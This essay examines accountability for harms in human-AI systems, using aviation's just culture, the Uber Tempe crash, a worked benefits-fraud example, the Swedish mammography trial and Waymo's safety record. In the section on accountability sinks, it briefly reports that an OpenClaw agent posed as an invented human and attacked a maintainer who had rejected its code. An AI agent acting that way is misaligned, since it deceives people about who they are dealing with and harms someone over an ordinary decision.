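The best evidence for withholding blame comes from aviation, where a pilot or an air traffic controller may be the only person who knows about a near miss. In 1997, a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of its incident reports. By 1998, it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to the Danish Civil Aviation Administration (2007). In 2001, parliament unanimously changed the law to require staff to report incidents, ban prosecutions based on their reports, and make the authority keep the reports confidential. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* adds that breaking this confidentiality became an offence. After two years, reporting had clearly improved, according to a paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

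The Netherlands had the opposite experience. In 1998, a Delta jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The court found them partly to blame but didn't punish them. Even so, reports from controllers fell by half, according to the journalist Julian Moxon. Dekker and Laursen write in PSQH, a patient safety magazine, that reports increased hugely in every reporting system that became confidential.

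Fear of punishment almost certainly keeps people from reporting, but more reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. According to FlightGlobal, a study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found that safety had improved in every respect except reporting and data sharing. So safety, which the study assessed partly by compliance with safety rules, can improve while staff remain afraid to report.

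Waller also claimed that errors in air traffic control fell dramatically after it adopted a no-blame approach. This claim relied partly on a publication by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. But in a July 2007 article in *AeroSafety World*, the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, an official of the American controllers' union said that the FAA's air traffic organisation "actually practices a blame and punishment culture". The organisation's head said its safety culture was very strong. Both had an interest in the matter, but their disagreement makes it harder to credit a no-blame approach with any fall in American errors.

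The Danish law also kept individual inquiry. It required each controller to explain what she had done, and exempted her from punishment so that she would. This supports separating answerability from punishment, which is a smaller change than Gogoshin's.

Aviation has since moved further from the idea of no blame. "No-blame culture" flourished in the 1990s, according to the foreword to a guide by GAIN, a network of aviation safety experts. The psychologist James Reason objected that it failed to confront people who deliberately and repeatedly took dangerous risks. Its successor, "just culture", protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who are reckless or malicious. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the FAA began in 2015 to deal with many violations through counselling or training, and kept fines for more serious ones, such as reckless or intentional violations.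 The FAA's *Compliance Program* reports benefits from a "non-blaming" approach. But AIN's *GAO Seeks Better Oversight of FAA's Compliance Approach* (2020) reported GAO's finding that the FAA had never evaluated whether the new policy met its goals.

Hospitals have adopted just culture too, with a similar exception for gross negligence and destructive acts. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* warns that hindsight distorts where people draw that line, because they judge the same act more harshly when the outcome is worse. There is less evidence of benefits than in aviation. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a review of 44 studies, found none that tracked actual reporting rates over time as a main outcome. Staff may also not believe the policy. *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture* (Logroño, Al-Lenjawi and colleagues,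 2023) notes that most surveys of safety culture show low scores for a non-punitive response to errors.

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate AI incident reporting from liability in the European Union, as aviation does. This seems sensible for engineers who notice a fault, but reports reduce harm only if someone studies them, and AI has little of aviation's system for studying them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases rely mainly on news reports because no specialist teams investigate the incidents.

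### Deterrence

Removing the threat of punishment could also make people less careful. Gogoshin replies that people can regulate behaviour in other ways, and that blame has no effect on AI. But blame can still affect the people who build, buy and run AI. The aviation evidence shows that people respond strongly to the threat of prosecution, though controllers responded by hiding incidents.

Whether punishment does more good than harm probably depends on what it targets. Toyota's assembly workers, Danish controllers and hospital nurses mostly made unintended mistakes, and they knew things their managers needed to know. An executive who cuts safety staff to save money acts deliberately and has time to think about the consequences. Threatening him with punishment may make him hide documents, but it also gives him a reason to keep the staff. The evidence for no-blame policies is mostly about people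 at the bottom of an organisation, so it gives little support for extending immunity to people at the top.

### What victims are owed

After a harm, victims want to know what happened and why. Judging the arrangement unacceptable doesn't answer those questions, and an arrangement can't explain itself to them. Kiener, in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?*, distinguishes two losses that people often confuse. He thinks that losing a target for blame, because nobody is blameworthy, may not matter much in some areas. But if nobody is answerable, people lose a moral conversation between equals, which could be a serious loss.

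Gogoshin can accept much of this, since she describes Kiener's idea of answerability as one legitimate way to give victims some satisfaction. But then she has to keep an inquiry in which particular people account for what they did, and she might worry that it would soon turn back into blame. A survey of Romanian nurses in the hospital review is mildly reassuring. Only 12.5 per cent had told a patient about an adverse event, but nurses who rated their workplace's safety culture higher were more likely to apologise to patients or families, although the survey can't show which caused which.

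### The retribution gap

People may want more than an explanation. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues as follows.

1. When an agent causes harm, people look to punish it or someone responsible for it.
2. As people use more robots, robots will cause more harm.
3. So people will look to punish robots, or those who make them.
4. Often neither will deserve it.
5. If people want to punish someone and nobody deserves it, there is a retribution gap.
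6. So the growing use of robots will produce a retribution gap.

Unlike a responsibility gap, which requires a harm that calls for blame, a retribution gap requires only that people want to punish someone. Danaher's first premise is therefore mainly a claim about psychology. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. They also tend to fit the penalty to what the offender deserves, even when they say they favour deterrence.

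Danaher's fourth premise is weaker for companies that take unreasonable risks. He thinks retributive blame requires at least gross negligence or recklessness, and that makers of highly autonomous robots often won't meet that standard because they can't foresee what the robots will do. But a company can know it is taking a reckless risk without being able to predict the particular accident, as with Matthias's lift.

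Danaher foresees three consequences: people may look for scapegoats, they may lose trust in the law and take revenge themselves, and opponents of retribution may find the public more willing to listen. Gogoshin is one of those opponents. She cites Königs's point that courts can impose penalties to prevent future harm, and that these may satisfy the public's desire for justice. But Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, fining banks didn't satisfy the public, and many people wanted individual bankers to suffer.

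The wish to see someone punished can't justify punishing a person who doesn't deserve it, even if doing so would increase trust in the courts. That would be close to what Rawls called telishment. So any decent approach leaves some retribution gaps open, however hard investigators look for culprits. But replacing individual inquiry would create more gaps, because people who did deserve punishment would also go free, and the public would have good reason to lose trust in the legal system.

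### "The system did it"

In April 1999, 440 squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport without import papers. A Dutch ministry had ordered them destroyed, so airport staff put them through a shredder. The airline, KLM, later called the order unethical but said that its employees had acted "formally correctly". In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies calls such an arrangement an accountability sink: a formal process replaces someone's judgment, and people who complain about the result can't find anyone who made the decision or can change it. For example, a passenger who loses her seat on an overbooked flight can complain to the gate attendant, but the attendant can only follow the airline's rules.

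Judging systems instead of people could give every manager this excuse. Davies thinks managers create some accountability sinks on purpose to protect themselves, while others arise because organisations make decisions on a large scale. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adds that some organisations present AI as objective and independent of human influence to avoid the consequences of their choices.

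Nguyen and colleagues also argue that in some arrangements, nobody can be held accountable, whatever individuals do, unless the arrangement itself changes. They used published research and 27 interviews with AI professionals to write 20 questions that check for the conditions of this kind of arrangement, and found 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent using an invented human identity attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. Nobody could identify the person who ran the agent.

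This is a good reason to judge arrangements, because an arrangement that lets people run agents anonymously is unacceptable even before an agent attacks anybody. But it doesn't show that looking for the individual was a mistake, since someone started that agent, and a rule tying every agent to a registered owner would have let the maintainer ask the owner why. People can use system-level evaluation as an excuse only when it concludes that the system failed and looks no further.

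Davies's "fundamental law", quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, can extend this argument. Under this law, people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it. The attendant at the gate can change very little, but the executives who wrote the overbooking policy can change a lot. "Exactly" is too strong, since a minister who can no longer reverse a decision may still have to explain why she made it. But by this test, the people who designed the process are usually more accountable than the person closest to the outcome.

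### Strawson's two attitudes

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes people can take towards each other. In the participant attitude, they respond to each other's good or ill will with resentment, gratitude, forgiveness or hurt feelings. In the objective attitude, they see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. Strawson thought people can take the objective attitude towards anyone for a while, for reasons of policy or to escape the strain of involvement. But he thought they could not take it towards everyone all the time, and that human relationships as we know them would not exist without the participant attitude.

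An inquiry that sees a driver only as an unreliable part of a machine takes the objective attitude towards her. It may spare her a conviction, but it also treats her as someone whose choices don't matter. Waller's defenders can again point to Toyota, where workers got more respect once managers stopped blaming them. Gogoshin also cites Derk Pereboom, who thinks disappointment and moral sorrow can replace resentment without making relationships meaningless.

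These replies show that people can withhold blame without treating each other as parts. But being disappointed in someone means thinking they could have been expected to do better, so it too requires a judgment about what that person did. Strawson's argument therefore counts against giving up individual inquiry for good, but not against accident investigators taking the objective attitude for a year while they work out how to prevent the next crash.

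### The three versions in Tempe

If investigators in Tempe had evaluated the system instead of the individual, they would have found the testing programme unacceptable, Uber would have had to change it, and nobody would have charged Vasquez, the driver. The aviation evidence gives this approach only limited support, because Danish controllers knew about incidents that nobody else had noticed, whereas Uber already had recordings of its drivers and rarely watched them. Immunity might usefully have encouraged drivers to say how hard it was to stay alert alone. But Vasquez was streaming a show against the rules, and even a just culture might not protect someone who deliberately broke them.

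Under replacement, the managers who cut the crews to one person would also have escaped individual judgement. They had time to think, and having to justify the decision personally might have made them keep the second operator. Herzberg's family would have had a finding about the test programme, but no right to hear from anyone who ran it. These objections, about deterrence and what victims are owed, defeat replacement. So does Strawson's, because Vasquez's choice to watch a show matters to how people should regard her. None of them defeats the more moderate versions, under which people still ask what she and the managers did.

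All three versions of the argument can be misused to excuse people by blaming the system. A report that criticised "safety culture" at Uber without naming anyone who had a duty to improve it would be an accountability sink, even if prosecutors were also pursuing a case.

Both inquiries took place in Tempe, but they were poorly coordinated. Polk, the Yavapai County prosecutor, cleared Uber of criminal liability in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company's safety management, the fullest public account of what Uber had done. Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez in 2020, after those findings were available.

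Someone who knows that people tend to stop watching a machine that seldom fails, and that Uber had removed the second operator, will judge Vasquez a little less harshly and the managers more harshly. This is a reason to consider the system first, at least when deciding who deserves blame. The order can't be strict, because investigators had to establish what she was doing before they could say how the safeguards had failed. A company also shouldn't leave a dangerous driver on the road while it waits for a report. But a prosecutor can collect evidence and suspend a licence before deciding who is to blame.

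## How to judge a human-AI system as a whole

Uber's testing programme is easy to judge because almost any method would condemn it. Most human-AI systems help some people and harm others, and the verdict on them depends on choices made beforehand about what belongs to the system, what to compare it with, which results count, who bears the harm from mistakes, and what matters besides results. An invented benefits office shows how much each choice affects the verdict.

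### The benefits office

The office receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. An AI system flags 180 of the fraudulent claims and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones. A reviewer then looks at each flagged claim. The office pays the claim if she clears it, and refuses it and fines the claimant if she upholds the flag.

Attentive reviewers clear 70 per cent of false flags and 10 per cent of true ones. Deferential reviewers, who show automation bias, clear 10 per cent of false flags and 1 per cent of true ones.

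| | Attentive reviewers | Deferential reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 490 | 490 |
| False flags cleared | 343 | 49 |
| Honest claimants penalised | 147 | 441 |
| True flags | 180 | 180 |
| True flags cleared | 18 | About 2 |
| Frauds caught | 162 | About 178 |

The deferential reviewers catch 16 more frauds and penalise 294 more honest people, or about 18 for each extra fraud.

No one could tell this from the AI's accuracy, which is the same in both columns. The AI catches 90 per cent of the frauds, passes 95 per cent of the honest claims and classifies 94.9 per cent of all claims correctly. But 73 per cent of its flags are false, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1.

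Reading a single review doesn't help much either. Suppose an auditor opens one file and finds that the reviewer upheld a flag against an honest claimant. Attentive reviewers do this with 30 per cent of false flags and deferential reviewers with 90 per cent, so the file could have come from either. To tell them apart, the auditor has to count how many flags the reviewers clear. Attentive reviewers clear 54 per cent of all flags, and deferential reviewers clear less than 8 per cent. Even this count isn't conclusive, because a low clearance rate is appropriate if the AI is nearly always right. If 99 per cent of the flags were true, attentive reviewers would clear only about 11 per cent of them. So the auditor also needs to find out which claims in a sample of the flagged ones were honest.

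Something similar happened with a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez (2026) recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see how often the program was wrong overall.

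### Three layers of evaluation

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) divides the evaluation of AI into three layers. At the capability layer, evaluators measure what the AI produces. At the human-AI interaction layer, they measure risks to the people who use it. At the broader systems layer, they look for effects on society, the economy and the environment.

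In the benefits office, the 180 true flags and 490 false ones are results at the capability layer. The difference between 147 and 441 wrongful penalties shows up only when someone studies the AI and its reviewers together. Assigning that difference to the interaction layer stretches the definition a little, because the reviewer uses the AI but the claimant is harmed. Broader effects might include honest people no longer claiming benefits because they have heard about the fines.

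Gabriel and colleagues make developers mainly responsible for testing capability, and the companies that build products mainly responsible for testing interaction. For example, a firm that adapts a general model for students has to check that the result is safe in a classroom, even if the developer has already tested how well the model answers educational questions. Gabriel and colleagues think public bodies and other outsiders are often better placed to study broader effects, because they know things that developers don't about fields such as finance or the environment.

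Evaluators also have to choose what to measure within each layer. To assess misinformation, they could count an assistant's false statements, test how many people believe them, or track how far they spread. An assistant that is seldom wrong but very convincing would look good if they counted false statements and bad if they tested belief. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that evaluation is never neutral, because someone has to decide how to value the results.

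Testing each layer separately isn't enough, because many of the hardest problems arise between layers, according to *Crisis Governance at the Joints*. For example, a law may require human control, but once an organisation has turned the law into a procedure, the operator may see only a prompt to confirm. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, add that repairing one part can damage another. Explanations meant to help people check an AI can overload them, so they check less. If the benefits office responded to 441 wrongful penalties by attaching a page of explanation to every flag, it would have to count wrongful penalties again before it could claim an improvement.

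### Where to draw the boundary

The system makes 490 mistakes about honest people if it is only the AI, and 147 if it includes attentive reviewers. Suppose that a tribunal reverses every wrongful penalty that reaches it, but only a third of the honest people whom the office penalises appeal. Including the tribunal reduces the number of mistakes to 98. If the reviewers were deferential, the number would be 294 even with the tribunal, twice the number with attentive reviewers and no tribunal.

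The widest of these boundaries also makes the office look best. A count of final errors leaves out the 49 people who won their appeals against attentive reviewers' decisions, though they went without money until they won. The office also relies on the people it has harmed to correct its mistakes, without paying them for the work.

Other people never appear in the records. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* considers drones that search a disaster area, and warns that people may come to be eligible for rescue only if they are visible to the system. People whose needs are hard to measure would then be left out. An evaluation that started from the list of people the drones had found could show excellent results for everyone on it while missing everyone else. Similarly, an evaluation based on the benefits office's records would miss people who are too frightened to claim.

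A sensible boundary for the system includes everyone affected by the results and everyone who could have changed them with reasonable effort. For the benefits office, that includes the managers who decide how many flags a reviewer must check each day, because a high enough quota will lead almost anyone to defer to the AI. It doesn't include the electricity company, even though the AI couldn't run without it.

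### What to compare it with

The office could instead pay every claim, let the AI decide alone, or have attentive reviewers check claims at random. For a fair comparison, suppose the reviewers check 670 random claims, the same number as the AI flags, and clear honest and fraudulent claims at the same rates as before.

| Arrangement | Honest claimants penalised | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every claim | 0 | 0 |
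| Attentive reviewers, random checks | 197 | 12 |
| AI alone | 490 | 180 |
| AI with deferential reviewers | 441 | 178 |
| AI with attentive reviewers | 147 | 162 |

Deferential reviewers spare 49 people whom the AI alone would have penalised, but attentive reviewers would spare 343. The AI with attentive reviewers also makes fewer errors of both kinds than random checks do. No arrangement makes fewer errors of both kinds than paying every claim, so whether the office should check claims at all depends on how bad each kind of error is relative to the other.

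The choice of comparison matters just as much in research. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, they expressed each difference as Hedges' g (roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), so AI helped them. But on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23), so on the measures used, it would have been better to use only that one.

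One research team asked people and an AI to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. When the task was to classify bird pictures, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone reached 81 per cent and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, the human made the final decision.

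Those experiments ended in mid-2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. The same researchers' update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, uses AI agents to find and read the studies, and covers 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the update's 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, so most leave out the comparison in which combinations tend to do badly.

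In the update, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger improvements over people alone, which is a reason not to treat Ahmed and colleagues' warning about explanations as a general rule. Both findings are correlations across experiments that also differed in other ways.

Sánchez describes a trial that shows the same gap in medicine. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with access and 74 per cent for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The small difference between the two groups suggests that the model helped the doctors little, but its higher score when working alone makes it unclear what the doctors added. However, because the cases were written, nobody had to examine a patient.

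These averages don't mean that combining people with AI is a mistake. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) attributes the 2024 result to too little attention to human learning. This is plausible because a participant who never finds out when the AI was wrong can hardly learn when to overrule it.

Results also depend on whether people can converse with the AI or only receive its advice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Alone, they got 55.5 per cent right. Working with GPT-4o, which got 71 per cent right by itself, improved their results by about 24 percentage points, and the pairs did better than GPT-4o alone. Even a model that got only 39 per cent right by itself improved their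 results by about 16 points. Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to experiments in which the AI gave fixed advice and people couldn't reply. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. The language models in the first set of data are old, and people would probably add less to current ones on questions like these.

Comparing a combination only with people alone can still be reasonable. As Vaccaro and colleagues note, legal, ethical or safety concerns sometimes rule out full automation, and then a combination that does worse than the AI alone may be the best option available.

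### Which outcomes count

To choose between the benefits office's options, someone has to say how bad it is to penalise an honest person. Let w be the number of frauds that the office should be willing to pay in order to spare one honest claimant. The loss from an arrangement is then:

loss = frauds missed + w × honest claimants penalised

This gives 38 + 147w for attentive reviewers, 22 + 441w for deferential ones, and 200 for paying every claim. Attentive reviewers do better than deferential ones unless penalising an honest person is less than about an eighteenth as bad as missing a fraud, which few people would accept. But attentive reviewers do better than paying every claim only if w is below about 1.1. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If we take that ratio as w = 10, the office should stop fining people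 and pay every claim.

That conclusion leaves out some outcomes. If the office paid every claim, more people would cheat, and the 200 frauds might become 2,000. The formula also omits reviewers' wages and the time honest claimants spend waiting to be cleared, which both count against using reviewers. Including any of these can change which arrangement scores best, so an evaluation that reports only a final score hides most of the disagreement.

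Effects on skill are easy to leave out because they appear when people work without the AI. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without AI found such growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before it was introduced and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. Other changes over those months may explain the drop, but a study of AI-assisted examinations alone could not have detected it.

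### The Swedish mammography trial

Few studies have tested a whole human-AI system as thoroughly as a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their X-rays read in one of two ways. Either two radiologists read each X-ray, as is standard, or an AI assigned it to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. About 90 per cent of the X-rays in the AI group went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

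| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44 per cent. Because the trial compared complete ways of working, these results include the effects of how the radiologists used the AI's advice, which a test of the AI on stored X-rays could not have shown.

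Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of the last one. They matter because a program could find more cancers at screening by picking up harmless ones while still missing dangerous ones. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20 per cent higher, and they narrowly succeeded. The trial is therefore good evidence that screening with AI finds more cancers with less work and doesn't make interval cancers much more common, but it isn't evidence that AI makes them rarer.

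Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. Some of the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women may be overdiagnosed, and treating those would only do harm. It is mildly reassuring that the AI improved detection of invasive cancers but not of the earliest, non-invasive ones, which are more often harmless.

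The Swedish trial's result also depends on its comparison with two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares the trial with a study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and a Korean study in which AI helped a radiologist who worked alone. Detection rose by 29 per cent in the Swedish trial, 4 per cent when AI replaced a radiologist, and 14 per cent in Korea. The review gives a combined figure of 13 per cent but advises against using it, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions. For a clinic with one radiologist, the Korean study is more relevant than the Swedish one.

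### Waymo's record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. The company itself found that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. The analysis covers 271 million miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026).

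Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a larger reduction for serious crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The three figures differ because they count different kinds of crash, but all of them favour Waymo.

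Yet on 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction closure and that the cars hit nothing. But it had already recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents involving closed freeway construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* The ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

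The crash figures can be accurate and the ban still justified. An injury count includes only harm that has already happened, but a car that enters a closed lane where people are working on foot is dangerous even if it stops in time. An average over all driving can also hide a poor record on one kind of road. Waymo began to offer the public freeway rides only in November 2025, so those rides probably make up a small part of the 271 million miles. And when three cars enter the same closure, the cause is unlikely to be three separate lapses, because the cars share software and a fault in one may be present in all of them, whereas a human driver's mistake is usually limited to that driver.

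The regulator's evidence is incomplete too. People also drive into roadworks, and a list of incidents can't show that Waymo does so more often per mile. Some freeway passengers will now travel with a human driver instead of a Waymo, and that driver may be more likely to injure someone. The best argument for the ban is that the incursions continued after Waymo took corrective action, so the company evidently hadn't understood or fixed the problem. The ban is also limited to freeways, and Waymo can return to them once it proves that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

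### Who bears the errors

Suppose a fifth of the benefits office's honest claimants, 1,960 people, work irregular hours. Their incomes change from month to month, which the AI tends to flag as fraud, so they receive 294 of the 490 false flags. If attentive reviewers clear the same share of false flags in both groups, the office still wrongly penalises 147 people in total, but honest claimants with irregular hours are six times as likely to be among them as the rest (4.5 per cent against 0.75 per cent).

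It also matters whether the same people suffer each time. If claimants apply every month and the AI works from the same records, the office may penalise the same 147 people each month. Officials with different habits would probably have spread their mistakes more widely. The size of the loss matters too, because the same fine may only annoy one claimant but make another lose her home.

Both real systems do fairly well on this criterion, based on the evidence so far. In the Swedish trial, the AI raised the share of cancers found regardless of age and breast density. Loupia reports that Waymo's advantage over human drivers is greater for pedestrians and cyclists, who don't get the convenience of the ride. But place can matter as much as the kind of road user, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the national figure.

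### Reasons, appeal and consent

Imagine two offices that each penalise 147 honest people and catch 162 frauds. The first tells claimants which entries looked false and how to contest the decision, while the second tells them only that the claim has failed a check. The second office is worse, even if nobody's penalty changes. Its claimants can't tell whether it has made a mistake, and even a fraudulent claimant could object that it is using its power over them without giving a justification they could assess.

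Explaining a decision isn't always more important than getting it right. If writing fuller letters took reviewers away from checking claims, a claimant might sensibly prefer a less detailed letter and a lower risk of a wrongful fine. But a short explanation takes little time to write, and the claim may be someone's only income, so the second office has little excuse for leaving the explanation out.

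Appeals also protect people against errors that no evaluator foresaw. Gabriel and colleagues accept that evaluation will always miss some harms, partly because people use AI in ways its makers never intended. They therefore want evaluation combined with records of accidents, recourse for people who suffer harm, and designs that let developers fix or withdraw parts of a system. If two systems have the same measured error rate and only one allows appeals, that one is the safer choice, because both probably make more errors than were measured. Measuring more isn't always better, since collecting data on users' well-being, for example, can intrude on their privacy.

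Consent is harder to apply. A Waymo passenger has agreed to the ride, but the cyclist in the next lane hasn't. A benefits claimant who ticks a box to accept automated checks has agreed only in name if the alternative is to go without food. Consent counts for most when people can refuse without losing much. When they can't, a public decision has to take its place. But a legislature that approved the benefits system because the AI was 94.9 per cent accurate would not have known whether to expect 147 wrongful penalties or 441.

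### A wrong done to one person

Rawls objected that utilitarianism, which judges arrangements by total welfare, allows gains to some people to make up for losses to others, as if they were all one person. The same objection applies to judging a human-AI system by its totals. An arrangement could give a benefits office the best totals and still wrong an individual.

Suppose a usually attentive reviewer upholds a flag against Farah without opening the payslips she sent. The reviewer should have opened them, and the office owes Farah an apology and her money, even though it penalises only 147 honest people when other offices penalise 441. The objection is right in this case, which is another reason not to let evaluating the whole system replace looking into individual cases.

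Goran's case is harder. His reviewer read everything carefully, but a former employer had filed a false record that made his honest claim look fraudulent. The office can tell him that any method of checking claims will sometimes make mistakes, and that an honest claimant had only a 1.5 per cent risk of a wrongful penalty, in return for a fund that fraud doesn't drain. Goran might have accepted those terms before he knew how his claim would turn out.

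That reply works if the risk is small, spread fairly evenly and expensive to reduce further. It fails if Goran has irregular hours, because in that case his risk was 4.5 per cent and the office was asking him to bear more than his share of the risk for everyone else's benefit. It also fails if the fine made him homeless and the office could have waited for his appeal before collecting it.

An office should set limits that no total can override, and compare totals only among the arrangements that respect them. A limit of zero wrongful penalties would rule out every criminal court and every benefits check, since all of them sometimes penalise innocent people. Suppose the office decided instead that no group's risk of a wrongful penalty could exceed 2 per cent. Its attentive reviewers would fail, despite having the best record of any arrangement that uses the AI. To pass, they would have to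 clear about 87 per cent of the false flags against people with irregular hours, instead of 70 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to Waymo. Its cars mostly injure different people from those human drivers would have injured, and nobody can name the people it has spared. If one of its cars ever hits a road worker in a closed lane, the 841 avoided crashes will still be a good reason to have allowed driverless taxis in cities, but the worker's family will need a different explanation for why the car was on a freeway after so many earlier incidents.

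## Who examines the system from outside, and with what powers

A benefits office that sets a 2 per cent limit on any group's risk of a wrongful penalty could check its own figures, but it would be tempted to count in its own favour, so someone outside the office should check them. "Outside" can mean at least three things, though, and a check can be external in one sense but internal in another.

### Three meanings of "external"

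The reviewer who opens a flagged claim is outside the individual decision, since the AI raised the flag and she can reject it. She can catch a mistake in that file. But she is not outside the system, because she works for the office, has to meet its quota and sees only what its software shows her. Vasquez, the driver in Tempe, was likewise an external check only on the car's individual actions.

An auditor or a tribunal can examine the system from outside the organisation. An auditor can compare the reviewers' decisions and ask who set the quota. But auditors usually measure an organisation against the law or its own rules, so an auditor who confirms that the office fined the right people is assuming that it should fine people at all.

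To question that assumption, someone has to step outside the rules the organisation takes for granted. A claimants' group might ask why the state looks harder for fraud among people on benefits than among taxpayers. Under Apel's shared duty to question the rules, everyone has to do this sometimes. An insider can do it too, since a clerk who has worked there for years may notice what her managers no longer see. In Tempe, the NTSB was outside both the organisation and the rules, since it was independent of Uber and also criticised Arizona's rules.

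Scrutiny is fully external only when the examiners neither run the system nor depend on those who do. A consultancy that hopes for another contract from the benefits office is outside the organisation but still depends on it.

### What an examiner needs

An independent examiner has no reason to go easy on the organisation. Maricopa County's prosecutors passed the case on because they had worked with Uber. An examiner with access can check people's claims against the records. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, and only its records showed otherwise. An examiner with expertise knows what to look for. A legislature that judges the benefits system by the AI's accuracy alone may be independent and powerful, but it lacks that expertise.

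The NTSB had all three, but it could only make recommendations, which Arizona was free to ignore. California's regulator could bar Waymo from the freeways, so Waymo had to respond.

These qualities are hard to combine. Many people who understand the most advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it, or have friends who do. Access often depends on the company's consent, which an examiner may lose by being too critical. Power can also reduce access, because people tell less to someone who can punish them. Dutch air traffic controllers reported less after the prosecutions. This is a reason to have one body collect reports and another impose penalties.

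Reviewers inside an organisation have the same needs. In *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* (FedScoop), Arthur Sidney, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argues that a reviewer can satisfy a legal requirement without having the information, expertise, time or support to challenge the system. He wants agencies to name officials who can suspend the system.

### Laws that rely on a human reviewer

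Many governments nevertheless rely on the reviewer. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a program's advice to release a defendant before trial.

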